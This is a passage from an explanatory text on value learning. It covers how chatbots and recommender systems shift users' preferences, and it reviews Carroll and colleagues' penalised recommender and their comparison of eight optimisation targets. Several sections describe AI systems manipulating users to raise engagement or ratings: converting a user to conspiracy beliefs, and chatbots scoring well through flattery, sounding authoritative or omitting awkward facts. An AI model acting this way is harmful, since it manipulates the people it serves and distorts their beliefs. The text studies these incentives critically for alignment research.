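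The conversations also took a few minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may have caused part of the shift. Participants who rated the AI highly were not detectably more likely to have shifted, so a learner that checks for influence by asking users whether they were happy with the conversation could easily miss it.

A shift that fades within minutes can still do harm if the person acts while it lasts. Someone who resigns from her job at the end of the conversation can't take it back once her usual priorities return. Other shifts last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements did so for two weeks after a five-minute chat. Neutral chats had no such effect. So how long a learner should wait before trusting an answer depends partly on what the chatbot was instructed to do.

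### How much answers vary anyway

People also change their answers when nobody has shown them anything new. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, deciding which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The same six cases appeared twice in every session. People departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the case, and more often when the case was hard.

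This matters for anyone comparing a single answer before exposure with a single answer after it. Suppose a woman gives her less usual answer with probability q, and each answer is independent of the last. The chance that two answers disagree is then:

2q(1 − q)

If q is 0.06, two answers disagree about 11 per cent of the time, and if q is 0.2, they disagree 32 per cent of the time, even though nothing has happened to her in between. A recommender or chatbot that treated every such reversal as a change in preference would often be responding to noise.

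Noise can't explain the results of the large experiments, because it moves people in both directions. A woman who chooses AI four times in five is as likely to switch from AI to human as from human to AI (0.8 × 0.2 in each case). Across a group, these switches roughly cancel out, so they couldn't produce a gap as large as 70 per cent against 46. But a value learner serving one woman has no group to average over, so it has to ask her more than once. If each answer has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, taking the majority of three cuts the chance of recording the wrong preference to about 10 per cent.

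Discarding the answers of people who waver would be a mistake. In the kidney study, people who weighed more factors were less consistent, as were people who took longer to decide, though to a smaller extent. Some of the wavering probably came from taking a hard question seriously. A few answers also go out of date. For the least consistent participants, a model trained on one session usually made more mistakes the further ahead it predicted.

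### When to ask, and what to measure

A learner should ask a person what she wants before she has used the chatbot for anything personal, and should ask on several days to learn her usual answer and how often she departs from it. As with a new feed, she should also hear a forecast and say whether she accepts it. Trials like the one by Kirk and colleagues can inform that forecast by showing how attached people tend to become. The questions should come from somewhere other than the chatbot, since Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile collected through a conversation may partly reflect the conversation.

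After that, the learner should wait before asking what the person wants. An answer given right after a conversation helps show what she thought of it, but is a poor guide to what she will want next month. It is better to ask after several weeks of use, when the novelty has worn off, and again after a break long enough for any passing shift in her preferences to fade.

The learner should keep its measurements separate rather than combine them into one score. Ratings show what someone likes, while unprompted use is closer to what she wants. Asking what she expected can reveal whether exposure corrected a mistake, such as the fear that a stranger would judge her. Shi and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could encourage users in emotional conversations to contact other people too. Their results give this some support, because participants who talked to a stranger found that they had been too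 pessimistic.

But exposure can change people's beliefs without correcting them. After a month with the warm versions, people were about 5 points in 100 more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious than people who had talked to the cold ones. Both groups had talked to the same underlying model with different settings, so the difference in their beliefs probably came more from the model's manner than from anything they had discovered about AI.

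The break is the hardest part to arrange. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company may find a month without it painful, and the pain would affect her answer. A company could instead survey people during breaks they take anyway, such as holidays, but those people may already have been the least attached.

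## A simulated recommender penalised for changing its users' tastes

People could object in advance if they had a forecast of how a feed or a chatbot would change them, but a trial can provide that forecast only after changing someone. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict such changes from records a platform already has, and then to train a recommender to avoid them. They knew of no earlier framework for weighing a recommender's influence on its users before deployment, and they call their own a first step. Carroll was also the first author of the 2024 paper about Bob and Diana.

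They were most concerned about recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement, because these have an incentive to make their users easier to please.

### Inferring tastes from menus and choices

At each step, the recommender offers a user a menu and she picks one item. Carroll and colleagues represent her tastes as a vector u and each item as a vector x. Her engagement with an item is u · x, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The platform records menus and picks but never observes u. To get from picks to tastes, the researchers assume that they know how people choose:

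P(x | menu, u) ∝ share(x) · exp(β · u·x)

This is the Boltzmann rule from the opening example, now including share(x), the proportion of the menu made up of items like x. Suppose jazz fills a tenth of a listener's menus and she picks it 23 times in 100. Someone with no preference would pick it 10 times in 100, so she prefers jazz. If β is 1, jazz must be worth about 1 point more to her than the rest of the menu.

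Carroll and colleagues consider an assumption of this kind almost necessary, because the picks alone leave too much undetermined. They point out that the designers of earlier simulations assumed more, specifying how tastes change as well as how people choose. Here, a neural network learns how tastes change. It takes a user's menus and picks so far and produces a probability distribution over her tastes at the next step. The choice rule converts this distribution and her next menu into a predicted pick. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit what people actually picked, without using any data on what their tastes were.

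To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the researchers let it choose a menu, then they draw the user's pick from the network's prediction, add both to her history and repeat. Many such runs give a range of possible futures. The researchers can also estimate a user's original tastes from her later behaviour and run a different recommender from that starting point. This would be useful for people such as long-time users of X, whose current tastes may already reflect years of exposure to its algorithm.

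When the assumed β was moderately wrong, the network still estimated tastes nearly as well as a calculation that used an exact model of the users, although larger errors made the estimates worse. A wrong choice rule also made the predicted picks less accurate, which a platform could notice. But two rules might still predict picks equally well and imply different tastes, as in the opening example.

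### Users who adopt convenient tastes

Carroll and colleagues used simulated users because nobody knows real people's tastes well enough to check such estimates. The simulation represents each user's taste and each item as a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between them, so an item at 130° is worth 1 to a user at 130°, 0 to a user at 40° and −1 to a user at 310°. All the users start near 130°, and the items are spread evenly around the circle.

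Their tastes change according to a version of a theory by Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*. On this theory, people adopt outlooks that shape how they judge their experiences. In choosing one, they consider how things will look from the new outlook as well as from the one they have now. In the simulation, the appeal of a new taste u′ to someone whose present taste is u is:

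V(u′) = λ · E[u · x] + (1 − λ) · E[u′ · x]

Here x is the item she expects to consume next, and λ, which the researchers set to 0.9, is the weight on her present taste. She is more likely to adopt tastes with a higher V.

Suppose the original jazz listener, before her month of jazz, expects to be offered only jazz from now on. If she keeps her tastes, she will rate what she hears at 3. If she becomes a jazz lover, V is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5, so changing is slightly more attractive. If she instead expects plenty of both jazz and pop, she can keep her tastes and listen to pop, which she rates at 6, so she has no reason to change. Elster's fox similarly adjusted to his prospects.

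A recommender can therefore change these users by shaping what they expect. They also overestimate how closely future menus will resemble the current one. After a menu that is 60 per cent jazz and 40 per cent pop, they expect about 77 per cent jazz.

Finally, the researchers made some tastes produce more engagement than others. Users with tastes near 270° choose most reliably, with a β of 4, and there is a smaller peak at 80°, where β is 1. Offered one item that suits her perfectly and one that leaves her indifferent, a user picks the first 98 per cent of the time if β is 4, but only 73 per cent if β is 1. A system that maximises engagement therefore has an incentive to move everyone to 270°. Carroll and colleagues built in this incentive deliberately, and acknowledge that not every real platform will have one.

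### The penalised objective

Carroll and colleagues pick two sets of tastes that they regard as fairly safe. One is the user's initial tastes. The other is the result of natural drift, which they approximate by the tastes she would develop if the system showed her a random feed drawn from the whole catalogue. They penalise a recommender if the items she chooses suit her new tastes much better than they would have suited the safe ones. They don't try to say which changes in taste are good.

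If r is the engagement value of the chosen item as judged by each set of tastes, the objective at each step is:

r(current) − a · [r(current) − r(initial)] − b · [r(current) − r(natural)]

When a and b are both ⅓, this simplifies to:

⅓ · [r(current) + r(initial) + r(natural)]

The researchers gave the three terms equal weight, so their penalty amounts to a weighted sum of selves like Pettigrew's. Bykvist would leave out the naturally drifted self, because the user never becomes her. But his convent example doesn't address one reason to include her here, which is that the recommender can't change her or the initial self, and so can't win their approval by making them easier to please. An endless synthesiser loop that the later self rates 10 and the other two rate 1 would total 12, against 18 for pop. On a scale with no upper limit, the later self would have to rate the loop above 16 for it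 to beat pop.

The original jazz listener's tastes stay the same if the system leaves her alone, so jazz totals 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 and also loses to pop. The penalised system would keep jazz from both her and the listener who had merely mistaken it for hotel-lobby music, since their ratings are identical. It would also tend to favour the tired Diana's preferences as strongly as the earlier Bob's. Because the method treats every change as a change in taste, it penalises learning as heavily as a real change in taste.

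### Results

To test the penalty separately from the forecasts, the researchers first trained recommenders directly on the simulated users and scored them by the users' true tastes. They compared long-horizon training with short-sighted training, which considers only the next response. The scores are totals for a run, averaged over 1,000 runs:

| Engagement judged by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
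|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural drift | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, long-horizon training achieved the highest engagement by moving users' tastes towards the profitable region. The items users ended up choosing had no overall value by their initial tastes, and negative value by the tastes they would have had through natural drift. An item at 270° is worth −0.77 to someone at 130° and −0.98 to someone who has drifted to 80°. Short-sighted training moved tastes in the same direction but less far, so a recommender can shift people's tastes without planning ahead.

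With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored far better by both safe standards, but its engagement fell about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. "Slight" is a fairer description when the comparison is with the unpenalised short-sighted recommender, whose engagement was only 8 per cent higher than the penalised one's. Some of the 7.49 came from making users easier to please, and anyone who sides with the users' earlier selves won't see losing that part as a harm to them.

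The penalised recommender's choices suited users' initial tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). The users' tastes had still changed somewhat, and they might reasonably complain that the service was choosing for their old ones.

The bottom row shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence for the penalty because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise that same sum. The researchers' case that users were better off rests mainly on their judgement that the shifts in users' tastes under the unpenalised recommenders look undesirable.

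A real platform would have to train and evaluate its recommender with the learned model. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained this way: measured by the users' true tastes, the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the model was poor at measuring harm. For the unpenalised long-horizon recommender in the table, it estimated the natural-drift score at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. It also estimated that the penalty reduced engagement by about 3 per cent, when the true reduction was about 30 per cent. The model ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, so a designer could use such a model to compare two recommenders, but shouldn't rely on it to establish that a recommender is harmless.

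The training data also made the task easier. Half of it came from a system that showed the random feed 80 per cent of the time, so the network had plenty of evidence about how users drift under that feed. A platform that sets aside only a few slots for exploration would have much less of this evidence.

### The random feed is also an exposure

Carroll and colleagues define "natural" by imagining a user who can see and take in everything on offer, rather than a small and biased menu, and who has full control over how her tastes develop. She is more like Railton's fully informed A+ than like someone whom nobody has influenced. Since no such person exists, they use the random feed instead, which they also describe as roughly equivalent to having no recommender.

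But having no recommender is very different from having a random one. Without a recommender, the pop listener would go on playing her favourite albums and hearing what her friends like. A random feed would play her sea shanties, techno, opera and jazz, in proportion to their share of the catalogue. This would expose her to a very wide range of music, so the preferences of the "uninfluenced" listener used as the baseline are also post-exposure preferences.

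This can reverse the system's decision. Suppose that after a random feed she would rate pop 5 and jazz 7. The jazz path then totals 8 + 3 + 7 = 18 and the pop path totals 6 + 6 + 5 = 17, so the system plays her the month of jazz. When natural drift meant leaving her alone, the jazz path totalled 14 and the pop path 18. A company can also shift the baseline by changing its catalogue. If it adds ten thousand conspiracy videos, Bob's random feed will contain more of them, and his "natural" tastes may move towards them.

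People may not treat a random feed as random, either. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a theoretical comparison of how much different recommendation policies shift opinions, cites evidence that users closely follow even random recommendations.

How a random feed affects people depends on how their tastes change, and psychologists have documented several ways this happens. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) gives equations for three of them. In mere exposure, people come to like what they encounter often. In one experiment the paper cites, each additional time people saw a product of a given shape, their rating of that shape rose by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In hedonic adaptation, enjoyment returns to a baseline. In another experiment, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between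 ten seconds and one minute into it. In operant conditioning, people turn towards things that were better than expected and away from things that were worse.

Their equation for mere exposure is:

u(next) = u + γ · (x − u)

Each item pulls the user's taste a fraction γ of the way towards itself. Random items pull in all directions and roughly cancel out, but each one also shrinks her original taste a little. If γ is 0.1, about 12 per cent of her original taste remains after 20 items. Her naturally drifted self would then be nearly indifferent to everything, so the natural-drift term would stay close to zero whatever the recommender showed her and would do little to protect her.

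A fourth possibility is biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, cite a proof by Hązła and colleagues that if everyone sees the same random items for long enough, such a population almost surely splits into two opposed camps. The random feed therefore has very different effects in different models:

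| How tastes change | What a random feed does |
|---|---|
| Mere exposure | wears strong tastes down towards indifference |
| Hedonic adaptation | has no lasting effect, since users return to a fixed baseline |
| Biased assimilation | polarises users who all see the same items |
| Adopting convenient tastes, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation | moves most users from around 130° towards 80° |

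A model trained on real data might show which of these happens on a given platform, but it would not justify giving an indifferent or polarised version of the user a third of the weight in deciding what she is offered.

Curmei and colleagues criticise an earlier version of the penalty paper for using the theory of chosen preferences without discussing whether it applies to people using recommenders. Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both papers. But Curmei and colleagues didn't test their own equations on data from a real recommender either.

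They also show that variety is a poor sign that a recommender is leaving its users' tastes unchanged. One simulated recommender offered only items in the direction a user's tastes had just moved. Under mere exposure, this kept users circling through the catalogue. It produced more engagement and more varied consumption than the standard method, which makes the best possible trade-off between engagement and variety when tastes are fixed. A platform that measured only engagement and variety would have preferred the recommender designed to shift its users' tastes.

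### Keeping tastes where they are

Dean and Morgenstern consider a simpler goal, which is to leave people's tastes unchanged. They arrive at it by showing how little high engagement proves under biased assimilation. In their model, a user's taste after item x becomes:

u(next) ∝ u + η · (u · x) · x

The step size η determines how impressionable she is, and the simulation rescales her taste to length 1 after each step. If a track is worth only 0.1 to her at first and η is 0.1, it is worth about 0.74 after 25 plays and over 0.99 after 50. A recommender could therefore keep playing almost anything she mildly liked and soon appear to match her tastes perfectly, having learned almost nothing about her.

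They therefore propose rewarding the recommender for how close the user's current taste is to her initial one, u · u₀. Always playing the item that suits her best works only if it matches her taste exactly, because her taste gradually moves towards what she hears. Someone whose taste lies halfway between folk and jazz would become a folk fan if she heard only folk. Dean and Morgenstern instead choose at random between items on different sides of her taste, with probabilities that make their pulls cancel out. She might get folk half the time and jazz half the time. Their proof requires a rich enough catalogue, a user who becomes less impressionable over time, and a system that knows her initial taste. They show when the system could in principle recover that taste from her responses, but leave a method that copes with noisy responses to future work.

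Dean and Morgenstern penalise change in a user's tastes. This differs from the initial-tastes term in the penalised objective, which a recommender could satisfy by playing her old favourites even after she had tired of them. Preventing change is an attractive goal for a feed of political opinion, since many people would rather a company had no effect on their politics, but it is a strange goal for a lifetime of music. Keeping someone's tastes fixed also requires active steering, because the system has to offset the effect of every item it plays.

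In Carroll and colleagues' model, tastes change only in response to what the system shows, though they mention that real tastes may also develop from within. If they do, a system that aimed to keep tastes fixed would work against changes the user had started herself. If Callard's student began to enjoy symphonies, for example, the system would play more of her old songs. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static, and they use natural drift to try to leave room for ordinary change.

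### What a test on real users would need

These experiments tested the penalised recommender only on simulated users. The study of X showed that a feed can shift real users' opinions, but it measured this with surveys and account data and didn't try to infer users' hidden tastes from the menus they saw and the choices they made.

Making that inference from real records is harder. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, describes a problem familiar to econometricians: someone who keeps watching thrillers may have acquired the taste by watching them or had it all along. The standard models let each choice depend on the previous one and allow people to differ in their lasting tastes. Showing people random menus of titles would also help, because those who already liked thrillers would then be no more likely than others to be shown them.

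Real users can also ignore a menu or leave the platform, whereas the simulated ones had to pick something every time. The researchers say that adding an option to pick nothing could fix this. They also expect real tastes to change through people's beliefs about the world, which would take much more, and more varied, data to capture.

A more basic problem is that the method defines a preference as whatever explains a person's choices at that moment. Bob may have clicked on conspiracy videos from his first day while sincerely wanting never to see them. The system would then record an initial taste for conspiracy videos, and the penalty would discourage it from changing that taste, even though Bob doesn't want to see the videos.

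A platform could test the method by using its existing records to forecast what users would choose under several new recommenders, then randomly assigning users to those recommenders. Accurate forecasts would show that the model can predict behaviour under recommenders that weren't in its data. To check whether the model had also identified users' tastes, the platform would have to ask some users, before and after the trial, what they wanted, and compare their answers with the changes the model inferred.

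Without such a test, it is safer to use the method to flag recommenders for review than to train them. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that designers investigate a recommender whose effects differ greatly from the safe shifts. If the method flags Diana's recommender, someone can ask her whether she wants to be nudged to exercise, whereas a recommender trained with the penalty may just stop nudging her.

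## Eight possible targets compared in one model

The penalised recommender scored each recommendation by an equal mixture of a user's current, initial and naturally drifted tastes, but its designers could have chosen many other targets. In the 2024 paper that introduced Bob and Diana, Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets by working out what a system would do if it pursued each one perfectly. They assume the system has accurate information about how people would rate everything and how its actions would change those ratings, so any bad result comes from the target and not from poor data.

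### A person whose ratings can change

Engineers usually describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward. It looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. One fixed function determines all the rewards.

Carroll and colleagues replace that function with a family of functions, one for each cognitive state the person could be in. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

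M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes everything that affects her ratings, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. T gives the probability that s and θ become s′ and θ′ after action a. Rθ(s, a, s′) is how highly she rates the step from s to s′ through action a when she is in cognitive state θ. Because T covers θ as well as s, the system's actions can change her cognitive state and therefore how she rates the same step.

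The model also lets a person in one cognitive state rate what happens to her in another, as a sober man can have a view about how his friends should treat him when he is drunk. The term rₜ(θ) is the rating that the person in state θ would give to step t, even if she is in a different state at the time. A policy is optimal for θ if it maximises the expected sum of rₜ(θ) over all steps. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every cognitive state the system could bring about. In such a problem, somebody has to decide whose ratings count before anyone can work out the best policy.

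The designer must still decide whether to rate each step by the person's cognitive state at the time or by some other state, even when treating that state as part of the world and using one reward function that depends on it. Once the designer has decided, the special model is no longer necessary. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward can represent any target of this kind, if its states record enough of the history.

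### Bob the believer and Derek the poet

At each step, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a believer, and leaving him alone returns him to his original outlook. His two selves rate the actions like this:

| | Left alone | Shown conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each Bob applies his ratings to every step, including the steps at which he would be the other Bob. No policy is optimal under both sets of ratings, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

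Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment. The original Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but a believer rates all the later ones, at 100 each. Over H steps, converting him scores −100 + 100(H − 1), while leaving him alone scores 10H:

| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Convert him | −100 | 0 | 100 | 800 |

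With more than two steps, the system converts him.

A defender of this target might say that Bob's −100 understates his objection. If he would hate to spend ten steps as a believer, he should rate the first exposure at −1,000, and the system would then leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets the original Bob adjust his number in response to the converted Bob's. If the converted Bob may do the same, each can keep making his number more extreme to outweigh the other's, indefinitely.

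Their second main example, adapted from Parfit, is a would-be poet called Derek. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue his ambition, but once he lives as a poet, he rates each further step at −10. A system that serves the initial Derek will make him a poet and keep encouraging him, because his initial self would rate all those steps highly. If that rating were 10 per step, the system's total for the 99 steps after he starts would be 990, while Derek's own ratings as a poet would total −990.

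### What each target would do

The formulas below sum ratings over all steps and use expected values where the outcome is uncertain. "Current" means the person's cognitive state at the step in question. Pₜ(θ) is the probability that she would be in state θ at step t if the system did nothing.

| Target | What the system maximises or requires | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ rₜ(current) | converts him | leaves him alone |
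| Final | Σ rₜ(final) | converts him | makes him a poet, but stops at the last step |
| Initial | Σ rₜ(initial) | leaves him alone | makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts | Σ over t and θ of Pₜ(θ) · rₜ(θ) | leaves him alone | makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time | Σ rₜ(current), but her cognitive states must develop as they would under inaction | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |
| Myopic | rₜ(current), one step at a time | leaves him alone | makes him a poet |
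| Privileged | Σ rₜ(θ*), for a state θ* that the designer picks | depends on θ* | depends on θ* |
| Unanimity | every reachable θ rates the policy at least as highly as inaction | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |

Only the constrained target and the unanimity rule avoid both bad results without requiring the designer to pick the right self, because a learner using either one never acts.

### Ratings made in the moment

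The argument for the real-time target is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Carroll and colleagues compare this target to recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

Bob's conversion is an instance of a general result. Carroll and colleagues consider a finite, deterministic world in which a person has two possible cognitive states and can't go back once she has switched. Suppose the best average rating per step she could have is higher after the switch than without it. They prove that a system maximising real-time reward will bring about the switch if it looks far enough ahead, because the gain keeps accumulating after the switch and eventually outweighs the limited loss on the way to it.

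The real-time target can override a preference that both selves share. In another of their examples, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence turns her into someone who rates being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Both selves would rather be left alone, but over ten steps the system influences her nine times and leaves her alone at the end, for a total of 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, compared with 50 for never influencing her. Bykvist's comparison of lives from the inside could also go against a preference that a person has on both paths.

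Myopic systems maximise only the next rating. The motive is that influencing users usually raises later ratings, so a system that ignores those ratings has no incentive to do it. Most recommenders in use work this way, as does ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback if we count a chatbot's whole reply as one step. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and makes the user trust the service less afterwards, and only a system with a longer horizon takes that loss into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon could also reward a system for getting users addicted, which takes time.

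A company can also build a far-sighted system by accident. Suppose a video site always picks the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, and regularly retrains its prediction model on the resulting sessions. Although each choice looks like a single step, Carroll and colleagues argue that under idealised conditions this process converges on the same policy as deliberate long-term planning.

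### Ratings from one point of view

People often understand their choices better in hindsight, which is the reason to use the final self's ratings. But this target gives the system even more freedom than the real-time one, because the earlier selves' ratings don't count. If there is only one step, a system that maximises real-time reward would leave Bob alone, but one that maximises final reward would convert him, because the converted Bob rates that step at 100. In Derek's case, the final-reward system encourages him to write until the last step and then stops encouraging him, probably because his old ambition then returns and his final self approves of all the poetry he hated writing.

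Carroll and colleagues see a similar target in chatbot training, where raters compare complete replies after reading them. If each word or part of a word counts as a step, the rater judges every step from her state of mind at the end of the reply. A chatbot can then score well by flattering her, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. Whether such training is myopic or serves the final self depends on what counts as a step.

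The initial target seems to remove the incentive to change people, since the system gains nothing from altering ratings that it ignores. A designer would come close to this target by learning once what a user wants and then training a chatbot to satisfy those wants over long simulated conversations. The initial target worked for Bob only because he started out sceptical. If he had been a believer when the designer collected his ratings, the system would have shown him conspiracy theories at every step, and would have converted him again if he had stopped believing. Collecting new ratings later may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a believer, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

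Derek's case shows that serving the initial self can also change a person into someone else. Carroll and colleagues give an odder example. Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for. He wants to drink two units and drinks one, so he rates his situation at −1. The system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and then he will drink two. The original Charlie would rate that outcome at 0, because it is what he wanted, but the anxious Charlie rates it at −5.

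In other cases, the initial target blocks harmless changes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person playing the cooking game *Overcooked* together, where doing a job makes the person enjoy it more. At first she enjoys only delivering finished soups. If she carried an onion, she would start to like that too, and would spend less time on deliveries. A robot serving her initial tastes would stop her from depositing the onion, even when depositing it would raise the team's score. A robot serving her real-time tastes might instead block the plates until she learned to like carrying onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate.

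The penalised recommender used a version of the natural-shifts target, which is meant to avoid freezing people in this way. This target doesn't help Derek. He would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so serving his natural self leads him into poetry just as serving his initial self does. The target also excludes helping people change in ways they wouldn't have managed by themselves, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

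A designer who is sure which self judges best can give that self's preferences priority throughout. Methods for removing biases from people's choices have a similar aim, as does Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Railton's fully informed advisor could also serve as the privileged self. This target works well if the designer picks the right self, but the designer needs a method from outside the model to do so.

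Many systems probably have a privileged target that nobody chose. Carroll and colleagues' comparisons with training practices assume, among other things, that a system can identify a person's cognitive state when she gives a rating. If it can't, the learned reward blends ratings from different people, moods and times, and training optimizes for that blend as if it were one person's settled view.

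### Ruling out influence, or asking every self

Carroll and colleagues themselves proposed the two most cautious targets. The constrained target lets the system maximise real-time reward, but only with policies under which the person's cognitive states develop exactly as they would have without the system. A music player could then choose the best order for the listener's pop songs as long as the order didn't affect her tastes. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only optimal policy under this constraint, because any useful action changes the person a little.

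The unanimity rule allows influence if every self accepts it. For a policy π, it requires that for every reachable θ:

E[Σ rₜ(θ) | π] ≥ E[Σ rₜ(θ) | inaction]

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it couldn't improve for one self without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call this rule ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". They took the idea from game theory, where a deal has to leave each party at least as well off as walking away. The rule generalises Pettigrew's test for nudges, under which people must approve of a nudge both before and after it. Since each self compares policies only by its own ratings, the rule doesn't need a common scale.

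The rule sometimes permits useful help. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the system can persuade Taylor to do either. The undecided Taylor likes both careers equally, the future cook prefers cooking, and the future teacher prefers teaching. All three think that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may persuade Taylor either way. But the rule doesn't determine which way, so an arbitrary tie-break would decide Taylor's career.

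More often it permits nothing. If even one reachable self thinks inaction is the best available policy, the system may do only what that self considers as good as inaction. Each exposure to conspiracy theories lowers the original Bob's total by 110, from 10 to −100. It raises the converted Bob's by 200, but a gain to one self can't make up for a loss to another. In Derek's case, the unhappy poet would rather the system had never encouraged him, which is enough to rule out encouraging him.

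The unhappy poet has this veto even if the system never creates him, because the rule counts every self that some policy could produce. Suppose a system could teach a woman Spanish, and she would be glad of it both before and after. If the system could also, under another policy, turn her into a person who despises foreign languages, that possible person could veto the lessons. The more ways a system has of changing people, the less the rule may let it do. Bykvist's convent example was a reason to leave merely possible selves out of a weighted sum, and it is also a reason to leave them out here. But if the rule counted only the selves that a policy actually produces, the unhappy poet would have no veto over leaving Derek alone, and the ambitious Derek's other possible successors would have no veto over making him a poet. The designer would again have to decide whose objections matter.

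Unanimity doesn't guarantee that people will feel better, either. The rule allows a system to frighten Charlie about dehydration, because every possible Charlie, relaxed or anxious, would rather drink two units of water than one. The anxious Charlie is equally anxious whatever the system does, so his anxiety doesn't affect how he compares two policies. The rule therefore approves a change that lowers Charlie's rating of his own situation from −1 to −5. The real-time target, which did badly with Bob, would not have frightened Charlie.

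### The same numbers for Diana

Diana's case has the same values as Bob's, with a nudge to exercise in place of the conspiracy theories. The tired Diana rates a nudge at −100, and the energised Diana rates it at 100. A learner with the real-time target therefore converts Bob and nudges Diana, while one that follows the unanimity rule leaves both alone. No target in the table above would make the learner leave Bob alone and nudge Diana unless the designer favours a different self in each case.

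The table would also describe good teaching. Suppose a boy hates novels, his teacher gives him one, and he comes to want another every week. If the ratings are the same, his education and Bob's manipulation are identical in the formal model. The table omits the differences we care about, such as whether the novels deepen the boy's understanding and whether the theories are true.

Carroll and colleagues chose these numbers, and a tired woman might not mind a nudge as much as Bob minds becoming a conspiracy theorist. If Diana rated it at −5, the two cases would no longer match. But comparing how much they mind assumes that Diana's points and Bob's are on the same scale, which the methods that infer ratings from choices can't establish. The example proves that two such cases could look identical to a value learner, but not how often they would. A designer could collect more information to tell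 them apart, but would first have to decide which information is relevant, which requires a view on what separates education from manipulation.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

One kind of extra information is what people want to want. Diana may be tired of being tired and wish she were someone who exercised, while Bob would be horrified to become a believer. The model can represent such attitudes only indirectly, through ratings of the system's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can rate the change from one cognitive state to another.

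This would give Bob and Diana different numbers, but it wouldn't protect Bob under every target. Suppose the original Bob rates the change itself at −K, on top of his other ratings. A real-time system still converts him if:

−100 − K + 100(H − 1) > 10H, that is, if H > (200 + K)/90

With K at 1,000, he is safe if the system has 13 steps, but it converts him if it has 14 or more. Any finite K only postpones this, because his objection counts once, while the believer's satisfaction counts again at every step. To protect him for good, his objection would have to be a veto, which brings back the problem of Parfit's young Russian, who wanted a veto over his older self.

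Preferences about preferences can also change. The economist David George, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, argues that these higher-order preferences usually stay the same when ordinary ones change, so we can use them to judge the change. For example, a smoker may wish he didn't want cigarettes. Higher-order preferences help less when they change along with the ordinary ones. After his conversion, Bob is probably glad to be a believer and pities his former self. And the original jazz listener may have no preference about her future tastes, so the system would have none to consult.

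### Judging the process of change

Another approach is to ask whether a change came about in an acceptable way, whatever the person thinks of it before or after. Nora Ammann, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, calls this the problem of legitimate value change. Elster and the violinist's case already suggested this approach. It is hard to state conditions that a designer could apply without first deciding which changes are good.

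Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as governing how a person's preferences develop while she uses a system. They propose that her values should stay coherent and rest on good information, that she should endorse on reflection how those values develop, that manipulation should stay within bounds, and that the process should leave her better able to act when the future is uncertain.

The condition about information best separates Bob from Diana, because Bob comes to believe falsehoods while Diana learns that exercise gives her energy. It also separates Bob's feed from influences that could push him the other way. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. Those conversations changed people's beliefs,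 as Bob's feed changed his, but the condition allows them if they worked by giving people accurate evidence. The condition is less helpful for the jazz listener, because someone can come to love jazz or get bored with it without believing anything false.

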